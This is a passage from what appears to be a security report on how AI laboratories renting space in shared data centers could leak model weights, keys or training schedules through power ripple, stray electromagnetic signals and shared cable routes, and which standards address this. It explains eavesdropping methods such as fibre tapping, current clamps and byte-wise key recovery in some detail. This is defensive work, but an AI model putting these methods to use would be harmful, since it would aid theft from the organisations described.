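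Separate equipment is expensive. The Riverside papers put the cost of data center power capacity at $10 to $25 per watt, or $140 million to $350 million for a 14 MW hall. The laboratory would pay for much of this through its rent anyway, so the extra cost comes mainly from spare equipment that it can't share. The landlord also could no longer sell 120 kW for every 100 kW it builds, and would need to charge 20 percent more per kilowatt to make up for it. At the 2017 study's rent of $150 per kilowatt per month, this would add $30.

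Filtering the laboratory's supply is a smaller change. A filter can weaken the ripple between 40 and 100 kHz, but it can't hide a training run's slow changes in power unless it also stores energy. Islam and Ren warn that filters don't remove the ripple completely, and that a badly chosen filter could block control signals that equipment sends over the power lines. Thiergart and colleagues include power conditioning, which cleans and steadies the electricity supply, among the protections against emanations in their draft SL5 standard.

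A landlord could also add electrical noise at the same frequencies as the ripple, or generate an opposite ripple to cancel it. Islam and Ren consider this inexpensive compared with replacing the power system, but it could require changes to the distribution equipment, and the added noise could waste power.

Delivering direct current to the servers would remove the need for the correction circuits that cause the ripple. But this would require a new distribution system and a new power supply in every server, and in 2018 Islam and Ren didn't expect the industry to make the change soon. Direct current also wouldn't stop the total load from rising and falling.

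### Hiding the load itself

Local energy storage can hide short changes in power use. If the laboratory's GPUs use 5 MW less during a two-second pause, batteries or capacitors can absorb the unused power and return it when the GPUs speed up again. That is only about 2.8 kilowatt-hours, a small fraction of what an electric car's battery holds. But the equipment must absorb and deliver 5 MW, so it would be much larger and more expensive than storing that little energy would otherwise require.

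Batteries are a poor way to hide the end of a training run. If the load falls from 14 MW to 4 MW, they would have to absorb 240 megawatt-hours to keep the supply at 14 MW for a day, and another 240 for each further day the load stayed low.

The laboratory could instead keep its GPUs busy with other work, or with meaningless calculations if it has none. At the 10 cents per kilowatt-hour that the Riverside researchers assumed, 240 megawatt-hours would cost $24,000. This might be worth paying for a few days to hide the date a major run finished. As a permanent policy it would be wasteful, and the extra work would also use cooling and wear out equipment. Dummy work can fill short pauses too, but it has to start and stop at the right moments or it will create a new pattern.

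Neither approach hides everything from the landlord. If the storage is inside the laboratory's own space, the landlord's meter records the smoothed load. If the landlord's batteries smooth the load further upstream, neighbours on the other side of the batteries see less, but the landlord's meter still records the original changes.

Limiting the detail in meter data is probably the cheapest defence against leaks from the landlord's records. The laboratory can ask the landlord to store only monthly totals, delete detailed readings after a few days and restrict who can see them. It could also pay a fixed price for its full capacity, regardless of use, so that the landlord doesn't need detailed records for billing. Averaging readings over 30 minutes would hide the short-term power swings of a training run but not its start and end, while a monthly total would hide most individual events.

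The landlord still needs live readings to prevent overloads and find faults. The contract can bar the landlord from storing them, but the laboratory would need an audit of the monitoring system to check compliance. The contract also does not cover sensors that a neighbour has installed in its own racks.

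## What can escape along shared cable routes and risers?

Besides power cables, a tenant's network cables, water pipes, air ducts, cable trays and alarm wires pass through the walls or mesh around its space, and most continue into parts of the building where other people work. Any of this metal can pick up a signal from a nearby server and carry it out, even without an electrical connection to the server. Engineers call metal that carries a signal by accident a fortuitous conductor.

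### How nearby metal picks up a signal

The changing magnetic field around a working server and its cables induces a voltage in any metal that runs alongside. Electric fields have a similar effect. For the magnetic part,

induced voltage = 2π × frequency × mutual inductance × current

Mutual inductance measures how strongly the current in one conductor affects another. It grows the longer the two run side by side and shrinks as the gap between them widens.

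Suppose a server's cable runs beside a water pipe for 10 metres and carries a stray current of 10 microamps at 1 MHz. If the mutual inductance between the cable and the pipe is one microhenry, the current induces about 63 microvolts in the pipe. A good radio receiver can detect about one microvolt on a quiet line, but a pipe in a data hall also picks up noise from many other machines.

The pipe then carries the signal past the partition. Magnetic signals fade quickly in air, but a signal on an ordinary copper network cable loses only about 2 dB over 100 metres at 1 MHz. Pipes and trays usually lose more because their brackets conduct some of the signal into the building's frame. The metal can also act as an antenna further along, especially where a section is about half a wavelength long, which is 1.5 metres at 100 MHz.

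It is unclear how much a neighbour could learn from GPU signals that travel this way. The research on GPU attacks didn't test whether the same information survives on a water pipe or another company's network cable.

### Keeping clear lines apart

US government installers call equipment and lines red if they carry unencrypted secrets, and black if they carry only encrypted or unclassified information. *MIL-HDBK-232A*, a US military handbook, tells installers to keep the two apart. According to NSTISS, this requires electrical separation as well as physical distance. Every wire from a red device must lead to another red device, or the data must pass through an encryptor before it reaches a black one.

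An AI laboratory could apply the same rule to its model weights and its users' text. Its GPU servers and the links between them would be red wherever they handle this data unencrypted. The line leaving the encryptor would be black, as would every cable belonging to a neighbour or the landlord.

For sites with less than 20 metres of inspectable space, which includes almost any cage, NSTISS recommends these distances:

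| Red item | Keep away from | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| Machine that meets the strictest emission standard | Black equipment and power lines; black wires, pipes and ducts that leave the inspectable space | 50 cm |
| Any other machine | The same | 1 m |
| Any other machine | Radio transmitters | 3 m |
| Wire | Black power lines, and black wires that leave the inspectable space | 5 cm, or 15 cm if they run in parallel for more than 30 m |

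The longer distance for parallel runs makes physical sense, because the pick-up between two straight cables that each contain an outgoing and a return wire falls roughly with the square of the gap. Moving the cables from 5 to 15 centimetres apart cuts the induced voltage to about a ninth. Pick-up by a pipe falls more slowly as the gap widens, because the pipe's return path is usually the frame of the building.

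These distances are a starting point for a specialist's review. They date from 1995, long before racks drew 100 kW. A site that can't meet them may still pass if the specialist approves filters or other protections.

A cage would often fail to provide the one metre of separation that NSTISS recommends for untested commercial servers. If the laboratory's racks are 2.2 metres tall and the landlord's cable tray hangs 2.7 metres above the floor, the gap is only 50 centimetres. The laboratory could move its racks out from under the tray, but it can't move them away from its own cooling pipes, because a liquid-cooled rack needs pipes that run right up to the servers.

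Signals can also pass between red and black equipment through a shared power circuit. NSTISS advises against powering most red machines from the same circuit as black equipment whose signal lines leave the inspectable space, unless one side has power-line filters. A neighbour's network switch is black equipment of this kind. If it shares a circuit with the laboratory's servers, a stray signal could travel through the power wiring into the switch and leave on the neighbour's network cable.

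NSTISS also recommends that red and black wires never share a tray or conduit. Optical fibres may share one, as long as no cable contains both red and black fibres and any black cable in a red tray has no metal parts.

### Nearby radio transmitters

A radio transmitter near a server can carry signals from the server that would otherwise be too weak to travel far. The transmitter's circuits can pick up the server's stray signals and broadcast them along with the intended transmission. The server's wiring can also reflect some of the transmitter's waves, changing them slightly as the server's activity changes. An eavesdropper can then look for small variations in the transmitter's strong signal, which may be easier to receive than the server's faint emissions.

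The US government appears to study this risk under the codename NONSTOP, but it keeps the definition secret. The public copy of the National Security Agency's *NONSTOP Evaluation Techniques* (1975) has nearly all its secret passages removed. In 2014, the agency released a redacted copy of the document's successor, CNSS's *NONSTOP Evaluation Standard* (2002). The website that published the 1975 document guesses that the term may concern radio communication systems in particular. NSTISS calls NONSTOP the main TEMPEST vulnerability of aircraft, ships and mobile military systems, which fits the guess, since all of them tend to have radios close to equipment that handles secrets.

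NSTISS recommends banning transmitters from rooms that process secrets, or keeping them 3 metres from most red machines if a ban is impossible. In the example building, the tenant upstairs is already far enough away, but a neighbour's server with a Wi-Fi adapter could stand 1.2 metres away across the aisle. The landlord might also hang a phone repeater, which strengthens mobile signals indoors, from the ceiling outside the cage. The laboratory could keep its servers 3 metres inside the mesh, but this would shrink the usable floor from 12 by 20 metres to 6 by 14, about a third of the area.

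The 3-metre figure doesn't depend on the transmitter's power, so it may be too strict for a weak Wi-Fi adapter and too lenient for a strong repeater. The SL5 draft by Thiergart and colleagues bans all wireless devices from its protected areas and requires organisations to remove or disable the wireless functions of any equipment there. A laboratory can follow this rule inside its cage, but needs the landlord's help to move a repeater or keep handheld radios away from the mesh.

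### From the rack to the meet-me room

Suppose the laboratory in the example building has two lines to the outside: an optical fibre that carries encrypted data to another site, and a copper network cable that carries a management link, which engineers use to restart equipment if the main network fails. Both run along a tray above the aisle, up the riser and into a meet-me room on the upper floor, where they connect to telecommunications companies' networks.

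Only the laboratory's staff, people the laboratory admits and, in an emergency, the landlord should be able to touch the lines inside the cage. The servers send unencrypted data to a network encryptor, which encrypts it before it enters the outgoing fibre, so someone who taps the connection before the encryptor can read everything. NSTISS warns that the electronics that convert electrical signals to light can also give off compromising emanations, so the laboratory should keep both these electronics and the encryptor away from the mesh.

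The copper cable picks up stray signals from the servers it passes. The laboratory probably encrypts its management link too, but encryption protects only the engineers' messages. The stray signals enter the cable from outside, after any encryption, and travel along it with the messages.

Cabling contractors can reach both the fibre and the copper cable in the tray, and so can a neighbour with a ladder if the tray crosses an open aisle. An eavesdropper can copy the encrypted traffic by bending the fibre until a little light leaks out. The content is unreadable without the key, but the timing and amount of traffic may still be visible. A model with a trillion 16-bit weights takes up 2 terabytes, so sending it over a 100-gigabit link would produce at least 160 seconds of continuous traffic. The laboratory can hide the transfer by filling the link with dummy data at other times. The eavesdropper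 can also pick up stray signals from the copper cable by clipping a current sensor around it, without cutting anything.

Glass doesn't conduct electricity, so the fibre itself picks up nothing from the servers. But some fibre cables have steel armour or a metal strengthening wire, which can carry a stray signal as well as a copper cable can. NSTISS treats red fibre cables with metal parts as metal lines. A cable without metal avoids this problem but is easier to crush or cut than an armoured one.

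The riser holds cables for all three companies in the building. A contractor who works for the tenant upstairs has an ordinary reason to open it, and could install a cable next to the laboratory's copper line. The new cable would pick up some of the stray signal without anyone touching the laboratory's line. The signal would be weaker after this second transfer, especially in a two-storey building, where the cables run side by side for only a few metres, compared with possibly tens of metres in a tall building.

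In the meet-me room, the landlord's staff and the telecommunications companies' technicians join lines by plugging short cables into patch panels. For government facilities, NSTISS recommends separate panels for red and black lines, with connectors that don't fit each other, so nobody can join them by mistake. A commercial room that uses the same connectors for every customer lacks this safeguard. If the laboratory encrypts everything before it leaves the cage, a wrong connection can interrupt its service but won't reveal the content.

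NSTISS also requires a combination lock on any panel outside the secure area that handles the most sensitive intelligence. A laboratory could ask for a locked panel too, though the landlord would probably want a key for emergencies. Beyond the meet-me room, a copper line may continue into the street and carry a stray signal past the building's guards and fences.

The simplest remedy is to end the copper line inside the cage. A media converter can turn the management link's electrical signal into light and send it out on a fibre without metal parts. NSTISS similarly calls for no further protection for television cables that enter a secure area as fibre, but says metal ones may need an amplifier that passes signals only inward.

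If the laboratory has a metal-walled enclosure, the fibre also needs a way through the wall that doesn't let radio waves out. A narrow metal tube works, because radio waves below a certain frequency can't travel through it. For a round tube, this cut-off is approximately

cut-off frequency in GHz = 176 ÷ inside diameter in millimetres

A 10-millimetre tube therefore blocks waves below about 17.6 GHz if its length is several times its width. NSTISS says optical isolators that use such a tube can provide more than 120 dB of isolation up to 10 GHz, which leaves less than a trillionth of the signal's power. It prefers them to filters, which always leave an electrical path for the frequencies they let through. The tube adds almost no protection to a mesh cage that already lets radio waves out through its sides.

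The landlord's own wires also need attention, because alarm sensors can carry stray signals out in the same way. NSTISS also warns that public address loudspeakers can act as microphones.

### Hardened and alarmed conduit

A protected distribution system is a cable route, such as hardened conduit (a strong, closed pipe) or an alarmed enclosure, that makes a line hard to reach or raises an alarm when someone tampers with it. CNSSI 7003 is the US government's instruction for these systems. According to Thiergart and colleagues, the normal rules for SCIFs, the rooms accredited for the most sensitive US intelligence, require protected distribution systems only for unencrypted traffic.

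The SL5 draft is stricter. It puts systems with direct access to the most sensitive models in isolated networks called Weight Enclaves. All Weight Enclave traffic that leaves the secured area must run through a protected distribution system, even if it is encrypted.

The likely reason for hardening the route is doubt about encryption. The draft lists as an open question whether states could defeat long-distance links protected by several encryptors in series. It also requires at least two encryptors from different suppliers on each connection between sites, so that a flaw in one product wouldn't expose the data. A hardened route adds protection if the encryptors fail. It also makes it harder for an attacker to cut the line, or to record encrypted traffic and decrypt it later with a stolen key.

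This protection mainly guards against tapping and tampering. A fibre without metal parts doesn't leak electrically, but a steel conduit around it could create a leak. NSTISS notes that the conduit around a signal line can become a fortuitous conductor and may need a non-conductive section. That section would be easier to cut through than steel, so the installer would have to put it where the laboratory can watch it.

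A tenant can install hardened conduit inside its own cage, subject to the lease. In the riser it needs the landlord's consent, because the landlord owns the shaft and other tenants use it. The work could involve drilling through floors, restoring the fire barriers and permanently taking up space that the landlord could offer to other customers. Someone also has to inspect the conduit and respond to its alarms at any hour, so either the laboratory's guards would need access to the riser or the landlord's guards would have to do the job. A laboratory that rents from a GPU cloud would have to seek the landlord's consent through its supplier.

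Even with consent, the conduit would protect the line only as far as the meet-me room. Beyond that room, the line enters a telecommunications company's network, which neither the laboratory nor the landlord controls. The draft's summary of physical protections mentions these systems for "nearby connections", so they may not be meant to cover the whole distance between sites, but the draft's detailed rule makes no exception for longer connections.

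### What to ask the landlord for

A laboratory can make several practical requests before it signs a contract, when it has the most bargaining power:

- A dedicated conduit from the cage to the meet-me room keeps other companies' cables away from the laboratory's lines. Even without alarms, it gives contractors less reason to handle them. If the riser is full, the landlord may be able to offer a locked section of tray instead.
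- Non-conductive breaks in pipes and ducts interrupt the metal path at the edge of the cage. NSTISS describes this as the normal treatment for pipes likely to carry signals into uncontrolled areas. Coolant still conducts slightly, so a longer break works better. Fire and building codes may forbid some materials in sprinklers or pressurised pipes, and safety rules may require metal parts to stay electrically connected to the building. In those cases, NSTISS suggests moving the equipment or grounding the pipe.
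- The landlord can remove dead cables, which previous tenants often leave behind. A disconnected copper cable still picks up signals, and an eavesdropper can use it without interrupting anyone's service. The contractor has to trace each cable first to make sure that nobody still needs it.
- A record of every penetration, meaning each place where a cable, pipe or duct passes through the boundary of the cage, should give its owner, purpose, material and destination. The National Counterintelligence and Security Center gives both perimeter penetrations and the control of unclassified cables their own sections in its rules for SCIFs.
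- An inspection after each change checks the record against what is actually there. A contractor who adds one cable to a tray can undo a separation that took months to arrange. The laboratory needs notice of work outside its cage as well, because it can't see into the riser.

These inspections should also cover shield connections. NSTISS warns that grounding a cable's shield through a long, thin wire can ruin the shielding at some frequencies, because the wire can act as an antenna. NSTISS recommends connecting the shield around its full circumference.

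The laboratory should measure which lines carry a signal before paying for breaks or filters. An engineer can clip a current sensor around each metal line where it leaves the cage, switch the GPUs between heavy work and idling in a known pattern, and look for the same pattern on the line. NSTISS says there is usually too little information without an on-site test to tell whether compromising signals are detectable on a line. Lines that clearly show the pattern need treatment first, though the others may still carry signals too faint for the sensor to detect.

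## What would an eavesdropper gain, and are there easier ways in?

A neighbour who picks up a laboratory's signals might hope to recover anything from one password to a complete copy of a model. These targets differ in size by a factor of billions, and the time needed to collect one is

time = number of bits ÷ bits recovered per second

The table below assumes an eavesdropper captures 5 kilobits per second, a figure from MIRI's *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* (2026), an American nonprofit's proposal for monitoring data centers under an international AI agreement. Nobody has publicly shown that an eavesdropper could reach this rate from a neighbouring cage. The times in the table are useful for comparing targets, but they don't predict how long a theft would take.

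| Target | Assumed size | Time at 5 kilobits per second |
|---|---|---|
| Encryption key | 256 bits | A twentieth of a second |
| Outline of a model's structure | 50 numbers of 16 bits | 0.16 seconds |
| One answer from the model | 1,000 tokens of 17 bits | 3.4 seconds |
| Load trace of a 60-day training run | One 10-bit reading per minute | 3 minutes |
| Fine-tuned weights added to a public model | 21 million weights of one byte | 9 hours |
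| A day of answers from one busy GPU | 2,000 tokens per second | 6.8 days |
| Full weights of a large model | 70 billion weights of one byte | 3.5 years |
| Full weights of a very large model | 1 trillion weights of one byte | 51 years |

The 70 billion weights contain 560 billion bits, which would take 112 million seconds to collect. If the laboratory stored each weight in 16 bits instead of 8, the time would double. A 16-character password is even smaller than the key, at 128 bits or less.

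An eavesdropper can't collect a load trace faster than the training run happens, so collecting those three minutes' worth of data would take 60 days. But a GPU that produces answers at 2,000 tokens per second generates 34 kilobits of text every second, almost seven times the assumed rate, so the eavesdropper would miss most of the text.

The estimate for fine-tuned weights assumes that the developer used LoRA, which trains two narrow matrices instead of changing a large one. For a large matrix with 8,192 rows and 8,192 columns, or 67 million weights, the narrow matrices can have 8,192 × 8 weights each, or 131,072 in total. Doing this for two large matrices in each of 80 layers adds about 21 million weights. An eavesdropper who recovers only those weights needs hours instead of years.

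MIRI considers a few kilobits per second tolerable for its purpose, partly because copying a large model at that rate would take a long time. The same limit would not protect a key. Even if shielding reduced the rate to 5 bits per second, collecting the key would take only 51 seconds, while collecting the 70 billion weights would take about 3,500 years.

### Keys and passwords

According to RAND, many experts consider it infeasible to leak a model's full weights directly through a side channel. RAND considers it more realistic to target a key that decrypts the weights or lets someone log in to a system that holds them. A 256-bit key can decrypt a trillion one-byte weights, which contain about 31 billion times as many bits as the key.

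An encryption key is also easier to guess from a signal than a model's weights are, because of how encryption works. AES, the most widely used cipher, processes data in bytes, and some of its intermediate results depend on only one byte of the key, so an eavesdropper can test the 256 possible values of each byte separately. A 256-bit key has 32 bytes, which makes 32 × 256 = 8,192 guesses for the whole key, whereas Horvath and colleagues had 5,106 candidates for just one weight. An encryptor may also use the same key for a huge number of blocks, which gives the eavesdropper many recordings to average.

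RAND cites an experiment in which Genkin and colleagues used $3,000 of equipment to extract decryption keys from outside a room. It also describes a CIA operation against an Egyptian embassy. The agency analysed the type of cipher machine the embassy used, then picked up its sounds with microphones in an office on the floor below, a position similar to that of a tenant in a shared building. Neither case involved a data hall, where noise and metal enclosures would make the signals harder to isolate.

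Makers of encryption equipment have also had decades to respond to these attacks. One countermeasure is masking, which mixes random numbers into a calculation so that the signal no longer depends on the key in a simple way. (This differs from the masking that occurs when many machines run at once.) A well-designed encryptor may leak much less than the servers around it, but the laboratory would need test results to know.

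A stolen key or password is useful only with other data or access. A key that protects stored weights is useless without a copy of the encrypted file. A key for a network link decrypts only the traffic encrypted with it, which someone must also have recorded. To use a password, an eavesdropper needs a connection to the system and often a second proof of identity.

An attacker could steal both an encrypted drive and its key. Thiergart and colleagues propose limiting how fast data can leave the systems that hold the most sensitive weights, and their draft requires larger transfers to travel on encrypted drives. The limit would make it much harder to copy a model over the network. But if an attacker stole a drive in transit and had recovered its key from leaked signals, the side channel's slow rate would no longer protect the weights.

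### Answers, structure and schedules

Prompts and answers can reveal valuable information about customers or the laboratory's research. Answers are also useful for distillation, in which a competitor trains its own model to imitate another, but if the model is on sale, the competitor can buy access and ask it questions. An eavesdropper has more to gain from a model that the laboratory uses only internally, especially one doing AI research. No public experiment has reconstructed a prompt from a GPU's radio signals. Horvath and colleagues used 50,000 recordings to show that the input affected the signal, but a private prompt may pass through the GPU only once.

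Public experiments have come closer to recovering a model's structure from a distance than any other target, but the structure is also easy to steal in other ways. RAND points out that many researchers and engineers need to know it to do their jobs, and that one of them could memorize it and leave. A rival could also hire one of them. The structure is not enough to run the model, but it could save a competitor some experiments.

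Knowledge of the training schedule could help a competitor plan a launch, but the landlord's meter records may already contain it.

### Other ways to steal a model

An intruder who reaches the weights over an ordinary network can copy them in far less time than any of these estimates. At 1 gigabit per second, copying a trillion one-byte weights would take 2.2 hours instead of 51 years. RAND lists 38 ways to attack an AI company and puts side channels in the same category as wiretaps and attacks on isolated networks. Attackers have used the vast majority of the 38 against real organisations. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* repeats much of this list, including leaked emanations, planted portable devices and direct physical access.

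Disconnecting a system from the internet still leaves other ways in. In a study cited by RAND, the security company ESET found 17 families of malware that had used USB devices to reach isolated networks over 15 years. All 17 were suspected of links to states. One expert told RAND that supposedly isolated classified networks make unintended connections about 300 times a year.

The experts RAND interviewed largely agreed that insiders are a danger. A spy can recruit an employee without admitting to working for a foreign government. For example, if an employee thinks AI is advancing too quickly, the spy can pose as an activist who agrees. The employee may then help with a theft they would have refused to commit for money.

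Planting a device can be cheap. A USB cable with a hidden chip that lets an attacker control a computer remotely costs about $180. At Sumitomo Mitsui Bank in London, thieves posing as overnight cleaners attached devices that recorded what employees typed. A landlord's equipment can also be a way in. RAND describes how attackers used the heating and cooling system of Target, an American retailer, to get into its network and expose the financial information of 110 million customers.

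Shah and Feldman focus on planted devices and altered components, which they argue take far less effort than a complicated hack. Their argument does not involve passive listening.

| Method | What it could yield | Main obstacles | Possible evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network intrusion | Weights, keys, text and research files | Isolated networks, limits on outgoing data | Unusual traffic, login records |
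| Recruited insider | Whatever the person can reach or remember | Vetting, rules that require two people | Access records, colleagues' reports |
| Planted device or altered component | Keys, passwords or data from the machine it is attached to | Getting into the cage, inspections | The device itself |
| Passive listening from a neighbouring rack | Structure and load; possibly keys | Weak signals, noise, unfamiliar software | A receiver inside a rack the laboratory can't search |

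### The case for dealing with emanations later

Public evidence suggests that a laboratory with limited money and staff should spend them on other defences first. Horvath and colleagues call their attack from a distance impractical for now. Full weights are too large to leak at any plausible rate, and a thief who wants a key has several easier ways to get it. Better vetting, fewer people with access and tighter control of outgoing data would each protect against methods that thieves already use.

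RAND's recommendations follow a similar order. Its measures for SL5 include advanced protection against side channels, such as added noise and deliberate time delays, but it generally advises organisations to put mature controls in place at one level before paying for the next. A shielded room would do little for a laboratory that still lets hundreds of employees copy its weights.

Simple failures can be enough to leak a model. RAND counts at least one irreversible leak, and arguably two, of models that were among the most capable of their time. Its examples are models from Meta and Mistral, and it attributes neither leak to emanations. Two cases are too few to predict how a state would behave.

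### The case for concern

Public research may understate what a state can do. American officials learned of compromising emanations during the Second World War, but according to RAND, the first unclassified paper on them appeared in 1985. RAND also describes many other cases of states developing new kinds of attack years or decades before anyone else discovered them. Research on GPU emissions is still young, and *Kraken* has already made close-range attacks much more efficient.

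The lack of known cases is also weak evidence that no attacks have happened. Many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said that the vast majority of the best-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. Passive listening would be especially hard to discover. The receiver sends nothing to the laboratory's network and stays outside its cage, so it could run for months without creating a login record or an unexplained visit.

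The danger also depends on how well the laboratory has closed the other routes. An attacker who cares mainly about cost will choose the cheapest method that works:

cost of theft = lowest of (network, insider, planted device, listening)

For example, suppose an attack would cost $2 million through the network, $5 million through staff, $8 million through tampered hardware and $50 million through listening. If the laboratory doubled the cost of listening, the attacker would still use the network. But if it isolated its network, vetted its staff and inspected its hardware until each of those routes cost $100 million, listening would become the cheapest. Further spending on the other three would then be wasted until the laboratory dealt with emanations.

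Stronger protection for GPUs could make the signals given off by the chip more attractive to an eavesdropper, because data would be harder to steal from the server's software and cables. Thiergart and colleagues want accelerators that keep data encrypted everywhere except inside the chip, so that an attacker who controls the rest of the server can't read it. They note that the protection in today's commercial accelerators is not designed to withstand physical attacks.

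Compromised equipment inside the cage could also signal on purpose through the same physical paths that carry accidental leakage.

Thiergart and colleagues want laboratories to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, within six months of deciding to do so. They concentrate on buildings and hardware because these take years to prepare. A laboratory that signs a five-year contract for a cage in 2026 could still be there in 2031. If it becomes worried about its neighbours in 2028, it may have nowhere else to go because little space is available. RAND allows an exception to its usual order for measures with long lead times, which an organisation may have to start early if it needs to move up several levels within a few years.

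A laboratory can accept these arguments and still deal with the network and insiders first. It can postpone buying shielding and spend very little on emanations at first, but it should consider them before it signs the contract for a building, because it can't easily postpone that choice.

### What would change the priority

The largest gap in the evidence is how much signal actually leaves a rack of server GPUs in a working hall. Someone could measure it at the mesh, on the floor above and on the shared cables, with the servers closed and running normal work. The Shannon–Hartley theorem, a basic result in communication theory that MIRI also uses, would turn such a measurement into an upper limit on leakage:

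maximum bits per second = bandwidth × log₂(1 + signal power ÷ noise power)

Bandwidth here means the range of frequencies the signal occupies. A signal that occupied 1 MHz and had a ten-thousandth of the noise's power could carry at most about 144 bits per second. At that rate, the 70 billion weights would take at least 123 years to transmit, but the key could take less than 2 seconds. Accidental leakage would normally carry far less than the limit, since most of the signal has nothing to do with the key or the weights. A state with better mathematics couldn't exceed the limit, but it could raise it by using a better antenna to improve the ratio of signal to noise, or by combining several frequencies and paths.

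A low limit on every path would greatly strengthen the case for waiting, while a high one would justify examining the signal's contents more closely. The SL5 team is building mock SL5 data centers in coordination with frontier laboratories, according to *Guy*, a profile of one of its members by the research programme MATS. The team may therefore be able to provide some of these measurements.

Separate tests of encryptors and accelerators could show whether keys are at risk. A manufacturer could let an independent laboratory try to recover a key from outside the closed equipment and publish the number of recordings it used. A neighbour would have little hope of getting a key, the most useful small target, if the laboratory failed after months of recording. But success within a day would give a tenant good reason to move or shield its encryptors at once, even if its model weights were safe.

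Only governments can say much about what states can do. The review that Senator Wyden and Representative Brown requested from the Government Accountability Office could help if it reports whether agencies have found this kind of eavesdropping in commercial buildings. One confirmed case would make the threat much harder to dismiss. If agencies had searched such buildings and found no receivers, that would be evidence against the threat, but weaker evidence, because a good receiver is hard to detect.

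Laboratories could also hire teams to attack them as a state would. If such a team still gets in through a contractor or a forgotten copy of the weights, defending against emanations is less urgent. The experts RAND interviewed disagreed widely about how much protection is enough against the most capable attackers. Some thought the measures for Security Level 3 would stop anyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the top state operations. Results from realistic tests would narrow that disagreement, even if laboratories shared them only with one another.

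The two sides also disagree about how long a laboratory can safely wait to add protection, which depends on how quickly it could do so in an existing hall. MIRI estimates that the materials to protect a group of eight GPU racks would cost between $35,000 and $150,000, or about 0.1 to 0.5 percent of the price of the racks. The estimate comes from three weeks of research, assumes mass production and leaves out guards and inspections. MIRI expects anyone relying on the design to build a prototype first and have experts attack it. A tenant could reasonably delay the expense if a prototype worked in an occupied hall and took only a few weeks to install, but would need to settle the matter before moving in if it required the landlord to rebuild the cooling or shut off the power.

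## What do security standards ask of AI tenants in shared buildings?

The US government has detailed rules on emanations, but it wrote them for its own systems and for classified information. The standards that commercial data centers usually follow rarely cover emanations. The most specific requirements for AI laboratories are in the SL5 draft by Thiergart and colleagues, which is voluntary and leaves several questions about buildings open.

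### Binding rules and advice

None of the standards described below by itself requires a private laboratory with unclassified weights to control emanations. But an obligation can come from elsewhere, most obviously from a government contract. Thiergart and colleagues cite a clause in the Defense Department's procurement rules titled "Protection Against Compromising Emanations". A laboratory that sells to the department should check whether its contract contains this clause and whether it covers the building where the model runs. If the laboratory rents its GPUs, its cloud provider and perhaps the landlord would have to accept matching terms.

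Companies can also make a voluntary standard binding by contract. A laboratory could write parts of the SL5 draft into its contract with a GPU cloud, which would then have to find a building that met them.

The US government came closer to regulating where companies keep model weights with the January 2025 export rule that Shah and Feldman describe. But the rule's requirement for separate servers would not have put any distance, wall or filter between two colocation tenants, and the government has since effectively abandoned the rule.

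### Emanations in NIST's baselines

NIST SP 800-53 is a large catalogue of security measures, called controls. Control PE-19, "Information Leakage", covers electromagnetic emanations. An optional addition, PE-19(1), requires an organisation to follow national policies on emissions security.

No organisation needs every control in the catalogue, so NIST's *Control Baselines for Information Systems and Organizations* (NIST, 2020) gives federal agencies three starting sets, for systems where a security failure would have a low, moderate or high impact, and a fourth set for privacy. None of the four includes PE-19 or PE-19(1).

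| Control | Subject | Security baselines that include it |
|---|---|---|
| PE-4 | Physical access to transmission lines | Moderate and high |
| PE-9 | Power equipment and cabling | Moderate and high |
| PE-18 | Location of system components | High |
| AC-18(5) | Antennas and transmission power of wireless equipment | High |
| RA-6 | Searches for hidden surveillance devices | None |
| PE-19 | Information leakage | None |
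| PE-19(1) | National emissions policies and procedures | None |

The high baseline covers radio signals that an organisation sends on purpose, but not the ones its equipment gives off by accident. It also leaves out searches for surveillance devices, though such a search might find a sensor that a technician had hidden in a cage.

An agency can add controls to its baseline, because all three security baselines include a risk assessment and a step called tailoring, in which the organisation adjusts the controls to its own situation. An agency that rented a cage next to an unknown company could decide that it needed PE-19. But nothing in the baseline would prompt it to do so, and a laboratory that copied the high baseline could easily overlook leakage.

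CNSS's *Categorization and Control Selection for National Security Systems* (2022) is a separate instruction for choosing controls for the government's most sensitive systems. It builds on the NIST documents, but NIST's baselines alone don't determine what the government requires for those systems.

PE-19(1) is also awkward for a private company to adopt because it bases protection on the security category or classification of the information, and an AI laboratory's weights normally have no official classification. The laboratory would have to decide for itself whether to treat them like Confidential, Secret or more sensitive information, and the choice could greatly affect the cost.

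### What a landlord's certificate covers

Landlords often show customers certificates or audit reports under ISO/IEC 27001 and SOC 2, two common information security standards. *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026), a report from the think tank Foundation for American Innovation, examines both, along with several NIST frameworks and the Cloud Security Alliance's control lists. It concludes that current data center standards rarely recommend sufficient controls on emanations outside classified environments.

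A certificate can still be good evidence that a landlord checks visitors, records who enters and maintains its locks, but it probably gives no indication of how much signal crosses an aisle or travels down a power cable. CoreWeave's requirement that its landlords comply with recognised security standards is therefore unlikely to protect its customers from this kind of leakage.

The Foundation for American Innovation looked only at data centers with one owner and one tenant, used for training frontier models. It warns that inference and other forms of ownership make the problem more complicated. A shared building adds a landlord and neighbours, so the gap in the standards is probably at least as wide there.

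For now, the think tank recommends starting from an established set of controls, such as NIST's high baseline, and writing an overlay that lists where AI systems need something different. The high baseline doesn't include PE-19, the control that covers electromagnetic emanations, so a laboratory that followed this advice would have to add it to its overlay.

NIST has begun work on guidance for AI data centers, after the US government's AI Action Plan called for technical standards for high-security sites. In the draft they published in July 2026, Guo and Tomlinson write that AI data centers lack established security standards and best practices. The draft was open for public comment until 25 September, and private organisations may use it voluntarily.

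The draft has a short section on customers who share a data center's computing, storage and networks. It warns of data leaking between them, side-channel attacks, physical tampering, and malicious attacks that use power or heat. Many of these dangers also exist between colocation tenants. However, the draft doesn't discuss emanations or TEMPEST, and it leaves the building, power and cooling to separate work. (The draft divides a data center into "zones", but these are functions such as storage and computing, not distances from a listener.)

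Guo and Tomlinson also describe a three-way trust problem. Users want to keep their data private, model owners want to protect their weights, and the data center operator wants protection from harmful code. Colocation can add a landlord separate from the computers' operator, and neighbours who have no contract with the laboratory.

The draft's suggested measures include confidential computing, which keeps data encrypted and isolated even from the company that runs the servers. This helps against a dishonest cloud employee with access to the software. It may not stop emanations, because the chip has to decrypt the data before calculating with it, and the calculation produces the signal.

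Future NIST guidance on emanations would most likely come from the separate work on buildings, power and cooling. A laboratory that signs a lease before then has to choose its own requirements.

### How SCIF rules treat neighbours

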